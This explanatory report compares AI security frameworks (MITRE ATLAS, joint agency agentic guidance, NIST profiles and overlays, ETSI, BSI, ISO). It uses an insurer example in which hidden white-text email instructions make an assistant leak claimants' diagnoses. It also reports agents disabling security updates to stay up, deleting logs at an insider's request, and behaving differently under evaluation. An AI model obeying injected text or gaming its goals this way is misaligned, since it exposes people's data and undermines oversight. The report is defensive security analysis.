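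ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one point in the attack, such as gathering information about the target. A *technique* is a way of achieving that goal. *Mitigations* are measures against particular techniques, and *case studies* break down attacks into the techniques involved.

In this scheme, the attack using an invoice with hidden text is a chain of steps. The claimant finds out that the insurer uses an AI assistant to read invoices (reconnaissance). The assistant then follows the hidden instruction (execution) and sends the file to an outside address (exfiltration). The insurer can break the chain at any step. If it can't reliably stop the assistant from following the instruction, it can still stop the file from leaving.

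Every technique in ATLAS is backed by published research or a documented incident, according to CyberDefenders. Since September 2025, the catalogue has also graded techniques by how much evidence there is of their use. The grade "feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A security team with limited time can use the grades to prioritise attacks that criminals have already used over those that have only worked in research.

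The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The most recent figures, from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, are 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, counted 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques after an update in November 2025. If so, the number of attack entries rose by about half in less than a year, and the number of mitigations by about a third. The slower growth in mitigations isn't necessarily a bad sign, because one mitigation, such as limiting an agent's permissions, can help against many techniques.

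Much of the recent growth concerns agents. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had helped develop more than 45 new or updated techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies, as part of work that expanded coverage of agents and language models.

### Joint advice on AI agents

The main joint document on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The six agencies released it on 30 April and 1 May 2026. They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario. The recommended practices come later, arranged by stage, and readers have to match them to the risks themselves. Here is one way to do it:

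| Risk category | The agencies' scenario | Practices that would help, and their stage |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | Give each agent the least access it needs (design, operation); issue short-lived credentials for high-impact actions (operation) |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker compromises an outside component | Keep a registry of trusted components (development); isolate agents from each other (deployment); check permission at each request (operation) |
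| Behaviour | An agent that installs software updates also deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to | Set explicit "do-not-do" rules (deployment); hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them (operation) |
| Structural | Agents keep handing tasks to each other until the system is overloaded, and one of them picks a malicious tool | Separate agents by function (design); allow only approved tools (development); limit resource use (operation) |
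| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell which one caused it | Keep unified logs of what agents send each other (development); define who owns the risk (deployment) |

The document is therefore organised by threat only in its first half. The second half groups more than 100 practices by lifecycle stage (designing, developing, deploying and operating). An operator who wants all the advice on privileges has to look under at least three of those stages and in an appendix on general security.

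The risk categories also overlap. The agencies present the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but the example is at least as much a privilege problem, because they explain that the agent had broad write access and accepted the request from somebody outside the privileged IT group. An organisation that took the category literally might try to train the agent to refuse such requests, when removing its access to the logs would be more dependable.

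Unlike NIST's taxonomy, the joint guidance also covers harm without an attacker. For example, the agencies warn that an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This would meet its target in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call *specification gaming*. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

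Several of the practices concern when a person should step in. The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. They also recommend giving an agent more independence gradually and taking it away after failures.

### Which tasks to give an agent

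Besides listing practices, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they advise organisations to consider other solutions first, including dropping tasks that have little value.

Taken literally, this would rule out many of the uses companies want agents for. The insurer could let an agent sort general enquiries but not handle injury claims, because those letters contain medical details. It would also rule out most of the agencies' own scenarios, which include agents that approve payments and retrieve customers' account information. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they advise, because otherwise they would have little need for rules on high-stakes approvals.

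The document is also somewhat inconsistent about low-risk tasks. The introduction says organisations should give agents only these tasks, while the conclusion says they should begin with them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition of the joint guidance last modified in September, still says that agents should be given "only" low-risk tasks. A company choosing its first agent can follow both pieces of advice, but one that has run an agent safely for a year and wants to give it more important work can't.

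### Controls in the harness

In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance on how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk. According to ASD, the harness connects the model to its tools, handles planning, checks outputs and coordinates between agents.

iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives the reason for this attention in its title, and reports that the agency was urging controls in the harness. If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious instruction, the next best thing is to limit what happens when it follows one. The insurer's harness, for example, could refuse to send a claim file to any address that isn't already on the claim. Hidden text in an invoice can't override this rule because ordinary software enforces it.

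The UK's NCSC has given similar advice. In August it urged sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). All of these can reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection even if no one has detected it.

Harness controls also have limits. They work best against harmful actions that software can recognise, such as sending, deleting or paying. A rule about addresses can't stop the assistant from giving an employee a false summary of the invoice, because the harness permits it to read invoices and write summaries.

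### What a list of threats is good for

An advantage of starting from threats is that each safeguard comes with a reason. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. Someone who has read about the firewall logs knows what this is meant to prevent, and can judge how much it matters for their own system. The software consultancy Thoughtworks makes a related point in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment. Its teams have found that without a shared vocabulary, organisations often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

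A catalogue of threats is also easier to keep current than a code or a standard. MITRE can add one technique without revising the rest of ATLAS, and it released several updates while the UK government's Code stayed the same. MITRE has also set up a process to investigate major AI incidents faster and advise defenders sooner.

But a catalogue can only contain attacks that somebody has already discovered. The joint guidance recommends ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling, then warns that "some attack vectors unique to agentic AI may not be fully captured". That caution is right, but the guidance understates what both sources cover by describing them as focused on weaknesses in language models. MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS by September 2025, and OWASP has a separate top ten for agentic applications, which the guidance includes in its reading list.

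They also suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that doesn't depend on a list of attacks. Analysts start with a loss that the organisation can't accept, and work out which actions and interactions within the system could lead to it. The insurer might start with "a claimant's medical details leave the company". It would find the malicious invoice, but also an employee who gives the agent the wrong address, or two agents that each assume the other has checked it. STPA can find problems that no catalogue contains, but each organisation has to do the analysis for its own system, and a small firm may not have anyone who can.

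Threat-based guidance is less clear about who has to do what. Vassilev and colleagues address their taxonomy to everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems. The joint guidance is better because it names an audience for each stage, but its wording is loose. The design section, for instance, is "most relevant" to developers, while vendors and operators "may want to reference" it when they choose a product. One recommendation, "LLM agents should consider the trust level of data sources", is addressed to the software itself. The agencies could have said who is responsible for building agents that do this. In the ETSI standard, by contrast, nearly every provision names a responsible party.

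The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposes its own division of labour. Model developers continue to work on defences against prompt injection, while deployers apply established measures such as sandboxing, limited access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. This split makes technical sense, but it also benefits the forum's members by making others responsible for most of the more dependable protections. The forum also treats the providers of tools and harnesses as a separate group, which the joint guidance does not. The software company that built the insurer's claims assistant probably belongs in that group, and it is well placed to stop the assistant from sending files to strangers.

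## How does guidance organised by control work?

Control-based guidance starts from safeguards that organisations already use and explains how each one applies to AI. A security team can then handle AI within the structure it uses for everything else. NIST has two projects of this kind, a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework and a set of "overlays" for its main catalogue of controls, but it had finished neither by late 2026. Germany's cyber security agency, BSI, has had a complete catalogue for AI cloud services since 2021.

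### Functions and controls

A *function* is a broad type of security activity, such as protecting systems or detecting attacks, while a *control* is a specific safeguard. The difference matters most to an assessor, who can use a control to ask which accounts the insurer's claims assistant uses, what each account may do, and who last reviewed the list. Asking only whether the insurer protects the assistant would reveal little, because almost any company would say yes.

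NIST publishes its functions and controls separately. The Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, has six functions, which NIST divides into categories and then into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. The controls are in Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a much longer catalogue that NIST wrote mainly for US federal agencies. An organisation can use the Framework to decide what to achieve and the catalogue to decide how.

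### The Cyber AI Profile

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, go through all 106 subcategories and consider what AI changes about each. This is the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which staff at NIST and MITRE wrote together. They consider each subcategory from three angles, which they call focus areas:

- *Secure* is about protecting AI systems, including their data and supply chains.
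- *Defend* is about using AI to improve an organisation's defences.
- *Thwart* is about resisting attackers who use AI.

Each subcategory has a proposed priority in each focus area. Organisations should usually address high-priority (1) subcategories first and moderate (2) ones next. Foundational (3) subcategories are less urgent but are not meant to be treated as low priority. A subcategory's priority can differ widely between focus areas. Keeping software maintained is a 3 under Secure but a 1 under Thwart, because neglected code is a target for AI-enabled attacks.

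Megas and colleagues call setting priorities "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They give a short reason for most of the high and moderate ratings but usually none for a 3, so a company that disagrees with a rating has little reasoning to challenge. They expect organisations to adjust the priorities to their own circumstances.

These are the ratings under Secure, with the number of entries in each function where the authors write that standard cybersecurity practices apply:

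| Function | What it covers | Outcomes | High | Moderate | Foundational | Standard practices apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy, roles and suppliers | 31 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Identify | Knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it | 21 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Protect | Safeguards such as access control and training | 22 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
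| Respond | Acting on an incident | 13 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Recover | Restoring systems afterwards | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 106 | 23 | 33 | 50 | 57 |

According to the guidance, an ordinary security programme is enough for more than half of the outcomes. If the insurer already has a good one, it can concentrate on the other 49 outcomes.

Megas and colleagues give no recovery outcome a high priority, which is surprising because they describe how hard recovery can be. They warn that an organisation may have to retrain its model completely, and that older versions may have the same flaw as the current one. This is the insurer's problem with the poisoned photographs, and they deal with it better than ETSI does. They recommend, at moderate priority, keeping tested backups of clean training data as well as of the model, and changing the data if it caused the incident.

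### One subcategory in full

Subcategory PR.AA-05 belongs to the Protect function (PR) and the category on identity and access (AA). In it, *least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. *Separation of duties* means that nobody can carry out a sensitive process alone. For example, the same person cannot both request and approve a payment.

| Part of the entry | Content |
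|---|---|
| Outcome | The organisation sets access permissions in a policy, manages, enforces and reviews them, and applies least privilege and separation of duties |
| General considerations | Treat AI systems separately from other entities on the network, with their own permissions and authorisation policies; give agents only the permissions their role requires |
| Secure: priority 1 | AI systems may need new policies on permissions, because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways |
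| Defend: priority 2 | AI can flag misuse of credentials that older rules might miss; review the privileges of AI agents periodically, as for other privileged accounts |
| Thwart: priority 1 | Standard practices apply; good access policies help against AI-enabled attempts to obtain credentials, for example by guessing passwords on a large scale |
| References | Twelve SP 800-53 controls, including AC-06 on least privilege, and outside sources such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP |

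The insurer can learn from this that its assistant needs its own permissions and that the matter is urgent, but not whether the assistant should be able to send email, or to whom. The entry under Secure says only that AI systems "may need" new policies and gives no example.

The draft could still change a lot. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, shortly after a workshop that Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's web page *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses the new federal term for AI, still listed the project's stage as "Reviewing Comments". A company can use the draft for planning, but it would be unwise to write the priorities into a contract yet.

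### Overlays for SP 800-53

An *overlay* adapts a general catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. Its drafters select the relevant controls, and can then change their wording, add explanations or fill in blanks. The SP 800-53 catalogue has many blanks, such as how often to run a scan, because it has to suit very different systems.

NIST started its AI overlays in 2025 under the name COSAiS, and renamed them COSIS in October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

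- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

Only the second has an annotated outline, which NIST (2026) published in January. Its two example uses are predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. The insurer's fraud detector resembles the screening tool, since both sort material that strangers send in. NIST assumes the organisation already has a security programme and has put in place SP 800-53's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

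The outline works through 11 controls and names nearly 50 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline. The other six are additions, such as threat modelling by developers and measures to prevent leaks of information about the model. NIST also lists the attacks that each control addresses, using codes from its own taxonomy.

RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities, is the best example of tailoring:

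| Part of the control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and scan for vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| Timing | Blank: the organisation chooses a frequency, a random process or both | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
| Explanation | Written for IT systems in general | Consider how to adapt existing tools to machine learning frameworks, fast-changing libraries and model files |

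An assessor can check the new timing. If the insurer retrained its detector in March, it should be able to produce a scan from soon afterwards. But the insurer still chooses the interval between regular scans. A conventional scanner can also find an outdated library with a known flaw, but it won't find the sticker backdoor in the detector.

NIST adds to the explanation of all 11 controls but doesn't change any of their requirements. It fills in a blank in only one control, RA-05. In SP 800-53, the explanation helps readers apply a control but isn't part of what the control requires. An assessor who keeps strictly to the requirements would therefore ask much the same questions about the AI system as about any other system, apart from those about the extra controls that the overlay selects.

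Some of the explanations are still useful. Under AC-06, the control on least privilege, NIST suggests giving the training pipeline, the running model and the monitoring tools separate identities, and limiting accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The insurer could let the account that runs the detector read the model file but not replace it, so an intruder who took over that account couldn't use it to install a different model. However, NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities, so an organisation that considers them and decides not to use them has still followed the advice.

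The work seems to be behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest document on the project's page. So the insurer can see roughly how NIST would treat its fraud detector, but has no comparable outline for its claims assistant.

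### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 also has functions, but they cover all the risks of AI, not just attacks. There are four:

- *Govern*: set the policies, responsibilities and culture for managing AI risk. This supports the other three.
- *Map*: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure*: test for those risks and track them.
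- *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and respond to incidents.

For the fraud detector, the insurer might map the risk that an honest driver loses a claim because of a bad photograph. It would then measure how often the detector rejects genuine pictures, and perhaps whether this happens more often with older phones. It could manage the risk by having an employee review every rejection. These steps would be worth taking even if nobody attacked the system.

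The four functions, which many writers call "pillars", are top-level headings for the framework's detailed advice, not security controls. Security and resilience together make up one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, privacy, fairness and others. Only one of its 72 subcategories is specifically about evaluating and documenting security and resilience. If a vendor tells the insurer that it has "implemented the four pillars", the insurer still doesn't know whether the vendor restricts access to the model's weights.

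The names add to the confusion because both of NIST's frameworks have a function called "Govern". It covers cybersecurity risk in the Cybersecurity Framework and AI risk of every kind in the AI framework. Megas and colleagues explain that the AI framework refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework, among other tools, for security. NIST was revising the AI framework in December 2025 under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

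### Germany's catalogue for auditors

BSI's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) covers cloud services that use machine learning. The provider describes its service and safeguards, and an independent auditor tests them against the criteria and writes a report that the provider can show to customers. BSI wrote the criteria but doesn't carry out the audits or issue a certificate. The auditor can assess only whether the safeguards are suitably designed on a given date, or also test whether they worked over a period of months.

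AIC4 builds on C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. C5 covers what AI services share with other cloud services, such as data centres and staff accounts. AIC4 adds criteria on security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. Under security and robustness, the provider has to assess attacks on the model and test how well it withstands them. The auditor of a photo-checking service could therefore ask for the results of tests with altered images, which are much more relevant to the insurer's problem than a scan for outdated libraries.

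An insurer that rents an AI service could ask for this report instead of sending the provider its own questionnaire. It would still have to read the report, because the provider might have tested for different attacks than those that worry the insurer. BSI published AIC4 in 2021, a year before the term "prompt injection" was coined, so if the service is an assistant that reads letters from strangers, the insurer would need to ask questions beyond the AIC4 criteria.

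### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the responsible development and use of AI. Each has an annex of controls, 93 in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and justifies any it leaves out.

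The certificate confirms that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope, but it doesn't certify a model. The insurer could hold both certificates while its detector contains the sticker backdoor, as long as the insurer assesses risks, keeps records and corrects the problems it finds. A vendor that advertises a "certified model" on the basis of ISO/IEC 42001 is misdescribing its certificate. The scope also needs checking, because a certificate for the vendor's head office may not cover the team that trains its models.

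Still, a management system is useful when a model keeps changing, because a good testing routine can be reused for each new version of the detector, while a test result applies to only one.

### Fitting AI into existing audits and budgets

The main argument for control-based guidance is that organisations can extend the security work they already do to AI systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have processes for planning controls and assessing whether they work. An auditor who reviews a sample of user accounts every year can add the assistant's account to the sample. A security manager who already pays for log storage can ask for more of it, which is probably easier than getting approval for a new AI security programme.

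Existing controls also work well against ordinary attacks on AI systems. For example, access control, encryption and monitoring help against an intruder who tries to copy a model's weights from a server.

Control-based guidance also keeps related advice together. The six agencies spread their advice on agents' privileges across several stages, but the Cyber AI Profile puts most of its advice on the subject in the category on identity and access. A company that buys a finished product is less likely to skip that category than a chapter called "development".

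### When a model is treated as one more server

NIST says the SP 800-53 controls manage AI risk by methods "similar to those required for any type of software". This approach is reasonable for the computers a model runs on, but less so for the model itself.

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.), for example, lists poisoning among the threats to stored data and gives protecting that data a high priority, but says the mitigations are the same as for other software, namely encryption and backups. Those would do nothing about the fraudster's photographs, which were already poisoned when the insurer copied them. Elsewhere the profile recommends recording where data came from and treating it as part of the supply chain, which would help. But a company that gives each row of the table to a different team could mark stored data as protected without anyone having looked at the photographs.

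NIST makes a similar comparison in the overlay outline. It recommends checking inputs for system commands much as organisations detect SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a website field. This can work when the input contains a command, but a forged photograph with altered pixels doesn't. The check would also struggle to protect the claims assistant, because a malicious instruction to a language model can be a polite sentence in plain English.

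Some failures don't involve an attacker. In the six agencies' example, an agent disables security updates to avoid restarts. That agent could have an approved account, recently reviewed permissions and complete logs. An assessor might find every control in place unless someone had asked whether the agent should be able to turn off updates.

NIST is aware that its existing catalogue, SP 800-53, may not be enough, and asks for suggestions of new controls in the overlay outline. It also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists an update of NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work. This affects the Cyber AI Profile, which treats standard practices as enough for eight of the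 13 Respond outcomes, because NIST may have to change some of those practices for AI.

The catalogues are also slow to change. The overlays use attack codes from the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, but NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, with a new index of attacks on agents, while the first overlay was still an outline.

Most audits are too infrequent to cover every change to a model. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Continuous monitoring is already a control in SP 800-53, and NIST has listed it as a candidate for the predictive overlay. An annual audit can establish that the insurer monitors its detector, but it can't cover a version the insurer installs a week later.

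## What does each kind of framework say about the same system?

Suppose the insurer gives its claims staff an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's internal files and can send replies by itself. A laboratory trained the model, a software company built the assistant on it, and the insurer runs it.

An email arrives that seems to be about a car repair. It also contains instructions in white text for the assistant to search for recent injury claims and paste the claimants' names and diagnoses into its reply. The assistant follows them. This is an indirect prompt injection. The sender didn't have to steal a password or break in, because the insurer had already given the assistant all the access it used. A rule about which addresses the assistant may write to wouldn't help much, since replying to the sender is its job.

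### Four provisions from the lifecycle standard

Provision 5.1.2-2 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to ensure that an AI system can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The malicious email clearly fits the standard's definition of an attack, but the provision doesn't specify how well the assistant has to withstand it. Nobody can comply with a literal reading, because no known defence stops every injection, while a loose reading would accept a filter that catches a few crude attempts.

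Provision 5.1.2-6, which limits the assistant's permissions to what its function requires, is more useful, but its effect depends on how the insurer describes that function, and the insurer can comply with either a broad or a narrow description. An assistant that "answers questions about claims" needs every claim file, while one that answers customers about their own claims needs only one file at a time. Under the narrower description, the sender of the email above would get at most their own file, as long as the insurer can identify the sender.

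Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their systems. Its examples of AI-specific attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the standard's introduction, so a team that models only those three attacks could miss the one that matters most here. A sub-provision partly makes up for this by requiring the analysis to cover any new or changed setting. If the assistant drafts replies for an employee to send, and the insurer later lets it send them itself, the insurer must analyse the threats again.

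The log that provision 5.4.2-1 requires would show the search and the reply. Investigators would also need the email that caused them, but the provision doesn't mention inputs.

The standard also barely covers people outside the system. For example, Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give system operators or end-users unintended influence over the system, but the person who sent the email is neither an operator nor an end-user.

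### The same email as a class of attack

Vassilev and colleagues describe almost exactly this case in NIST's taxonomy. In one example, an attacker makes a model in an email client forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox. In another, a malicious email tells the model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, so the attack spreads like a worm. They point out that the attacker is a third party and the system's main user is often the victim.

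In the taxonomy's terms, the insurer faces a privacy attack on a generative AI system during deployment. The attacker's capability is "resource control", which means controlling something the model will read. The attacker needs to know very little about the assistant other than that it exists.

The taxonomy lists several mitigations for this class. The laboratory can train the model to trust some sources of instructions more than others. Software can remove instructions from the email before the model reads it, or mark the email's text as untrusted. A separate detector, often another language model, can look for injections. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that current mitigations "do not offer full protection", and suggest that designers assume injections are possible whenever a model reads untrusted material.

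One design they mention uses several models with different permissions, and another allows contact with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. The software company could combine the two:

1. The first model reads the email but can't search files or send anything.
2. It fills in a form with two fields, the claim number and one of ten types of question.
3. Ordinary software rejects the form if either field contains anything else.
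4. The second model, which can search and send, sees only the form.

The hidden instruction can't reach the second model because neither field has room for it. It could still make the first model enter the wrong claim number, so the software should also check that the claim belongs to the sender. The main disadvantage is that the assistant can't answer questions outside the ten types. If the software company adds a free-text box to solve this, the attacker's instruction can reach the second model through it.

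NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on the draft of the next edition, which may make this advice more specific to agents.

### Four controls from the general catalogue

Megas and colleagues list filtering, summarising and writing emails among the uses their Cyber AI Profile covers. For specific controls, however, the insurer has to use NIST's general SP 800-53 catalogue, because NIST has not yet published a draft overlay for assistants or agents. Four controls are especially relevant:

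- *AC-06, least privilege*, applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which includes the assistant. If the assistant simply inherits a claims handler's access, it can open every file the handler can, and so can a stranger whose email it obeys.
- *SI-10, input validation*, lets the organisation choose which inputs to check. (SI stands for "system and information integrity" here, not super intelligence.) This works well for a field that must contain a date, but a malicious email is still a valid email.
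- *AU-02, event logging*, has the organisation decide which events to record. These can include incoming emails if someone thinks of it.
- *IR-04, incident handling*, covers preparation, detection, containment and recovery. The insurer would need to know in advance how to stop the assistant from sending and how to find out whose records it disclosed.

These controls would be familiar to any security team, but none of them describes the attack. NIST (2026) discussed a similar problem with the Cyber AI Profile in a paper for a working session in May. One option was to add a separate section on agents, covering risks such as goal hijacking, insecure access to tools and misuse of privileges. This would add a short threat-based chapter to a control-based document. Readers could see how an attack works, but they would have to find the relevant outcomes themselves. The other option was to put the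 advice on agents under the individual outcomes, but then the advice relevant to the email attack might be spread over a dozen rows.

### The three forms side by side

ETSI and NIST both have companion documents on assessment, so the last column below only indicates what an assessor could reasonably accept. The taxonomy mostly doesn't specify who should apply a mitigation, so its rows list the parties best placed to do it.

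| Entry | Who acts | When | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifecycle: EN 304 223** | | | |
| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks | Developers and system operators | Design | Results of tests with malicious emails (no pass mark given) |
| 5.1.2-6: limit permissions | Developers and system operators | Design | A list of permissions, with a reason and a risk assessment for each |
| 5.1.3-1: model threats | Developers and system operators | Design, and when settings change | A dated threat model that includes malicious emails |
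| 5.4.2-1: log actions | System operators | Maintenance | Log entries for a sample search and reply |
| **Threat: NIST's taxonomy** | | | |
| Train the model to rank sources of instructions | Laboratory | Before release | Attack success rates before and after the training |
| Detect or filter injections | Software company or insurer | As each email arrives | Tests with emails written to defeat that filter |
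| Separate reading from acting | Software company | Design | A demonstration that the model reading emails can't search or send |
| **Control: SP 800-53** | | | |
| AC-06: least privilege | Insurer | Before launch and at access reviews | The assistant's actual permissions and the latest review |
| SI-10: input validation | Insurer | As each email arrives | The filter's rules and test results |
| AU-02: event logging | Insurer | Before launch and at set reviews | One record linking an email to the search and reply it caused |
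| IR-04: incident handling | Insurer | Before and during an incident | Notes from a rehearsal in which staff shut off the assistant |

The entries overlap most on limiting what the assistant can do. This is also the only kind of safeguard in the table that still helps when every filter has failed and nobody has noticed yet. If the insurer can make only one improvement, it should probably narrow the assistant's access to files.

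The forms differ more in whom they make responsible. The control rows make the insurer responsible for everything, because SP 800-53 addresses the organisation that runs the system. But the insurer can't retrain the laboratory's model or split the software company's assistant in two. It can only ask for these changes when it negotiates the contract, and it needs the threat rows to know what to ask for.

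Evidence that the filter works needs particular care. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a new defence also try to break it, but this takes time, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. A vendor's result on a fixed set of old malicious emails is therefore weak evidence. The taxonomy also mentions AgentDojo, a framework for testing whether data from outside tools can hijack an agent. Its tests are close to the insurer's situation, but they are public, so attackers can study them too.

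### A filter that stops 99% of malicious emails

Suppose the insurer buys a filter that stops 99% of malicious emails, and 10,000 of them arrive over a year:

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100

So 100 malicious emails reach the assistant, but fewer may cause leaks, because the assistant may ignore some of the instructions and its permissions may make others harmless. 100 emails might do very little damage if the assistant can open only the sender's own claim, but even one could be disastrous if it can search the whole archive.

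The average also doesn't show what a determined attacker can do. If each differently worded email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and the filter may stop none of the copies.

None of the frameworks specifies whether 100 is acceptable. ETSI tells system operators to choose controls based on several considerations, including cost and their own risk tolerance. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework includes setting a risk tolerance among its outcomes, but the organisation picks the level. NIST (2026) acknowledged in a paper for its April working session that even ranking the outcomes is difficult, because priorities can differ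 with how an organisation uses AI and how mature it is.

The six agencies' advice on low-risk tasks comes closest to an answer, and it would rule out this assistant no matter how good its filter was.

A single acceptable failure rate for everyone wouldn't make much sense, since a rate that is fine for a mailbox that takes canteen bookings could be unacceptable for one that handles medical records. But the insurer should decide what rate it will accept before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the filter achieves.

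### The case for combining the forms

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compare functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches and recommend using all three. "Functional" is their term for frameworks like NIST's, which start from functions or controls. The authors work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They write for developers of the most capable models and are concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. An insurer's mailbox is a much smaller problem, but most of the comparison applies to it as well:

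| Form | Readers it suits | What it shows about the email assistant | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Project managers, engineers, buyers | Which decisions to make before launch, and who makes them | The attacker, and safeguards needed at every stage |
| Threat | Security engineers, testers | How the email works and which defences are unreliable | Who has to act, and failures without an attacker |
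| Control or functional | Security managers, auditors, executives | Whether existing access rules, logs and incident plans cover the assistant | Whether the controls together stop this attack |

Ee and colleagues argue that broad functions such as governance and access control can protect against threats nobody has identified yet. However, a framework built around these functions makes it hard to set priorities or judge whether the safeguards cover a particular threat. A lifecycle framework encourages developers to fix problems early, but it centres on the organisation's own work and can leave outsiders, such as the sender of the email, "out of frame". A threat-based framework includes these outsiders but is of little use when nobody is attacking. If the assistant mixed up two customers with the same surname and sent one of them the other's diagnosis, the taxonomy would not help, but tighter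 permissions might have prevented the mistake.

The paper's best evidence for combining approaches is a small exercise. Ee and colleagues compared the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and then with a six-stage lifecycle. The first comparison showed that the companies had promised a lot of testing but hadn't tied the results to decisions about whether to release a model. The second showed that most of the commitments concerned the later stages, with little about preventing problems early on. Both comparisons pointed to weak monitoring after release.

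Each approach revealed something the other had not made obvious. But the authors did the sorting themselves, call part of their method crude, and left out the threat-based approach because it had too few resources at the time. The exercise is good evidence that a second framework can reveal gaps in a list of promises, but it doesn't show that companies using several frameworks suffer fewer successful attacks.

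The broader argument is for "defence in depth", which means never relying on a single layer of protection. Ee and colleagues borrow the idea partly from nuclear power, where the layers also have to be independent. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. For the insurer, a second filter that also stops 99% would reduce the 100 emails to one, but only if its failures are independent of the first filter's. If both filters use the same language model, most of the 100 may get past both. Using more frameworks doesn't add layers of protection, although it may help the insurer notice which layers are missing.

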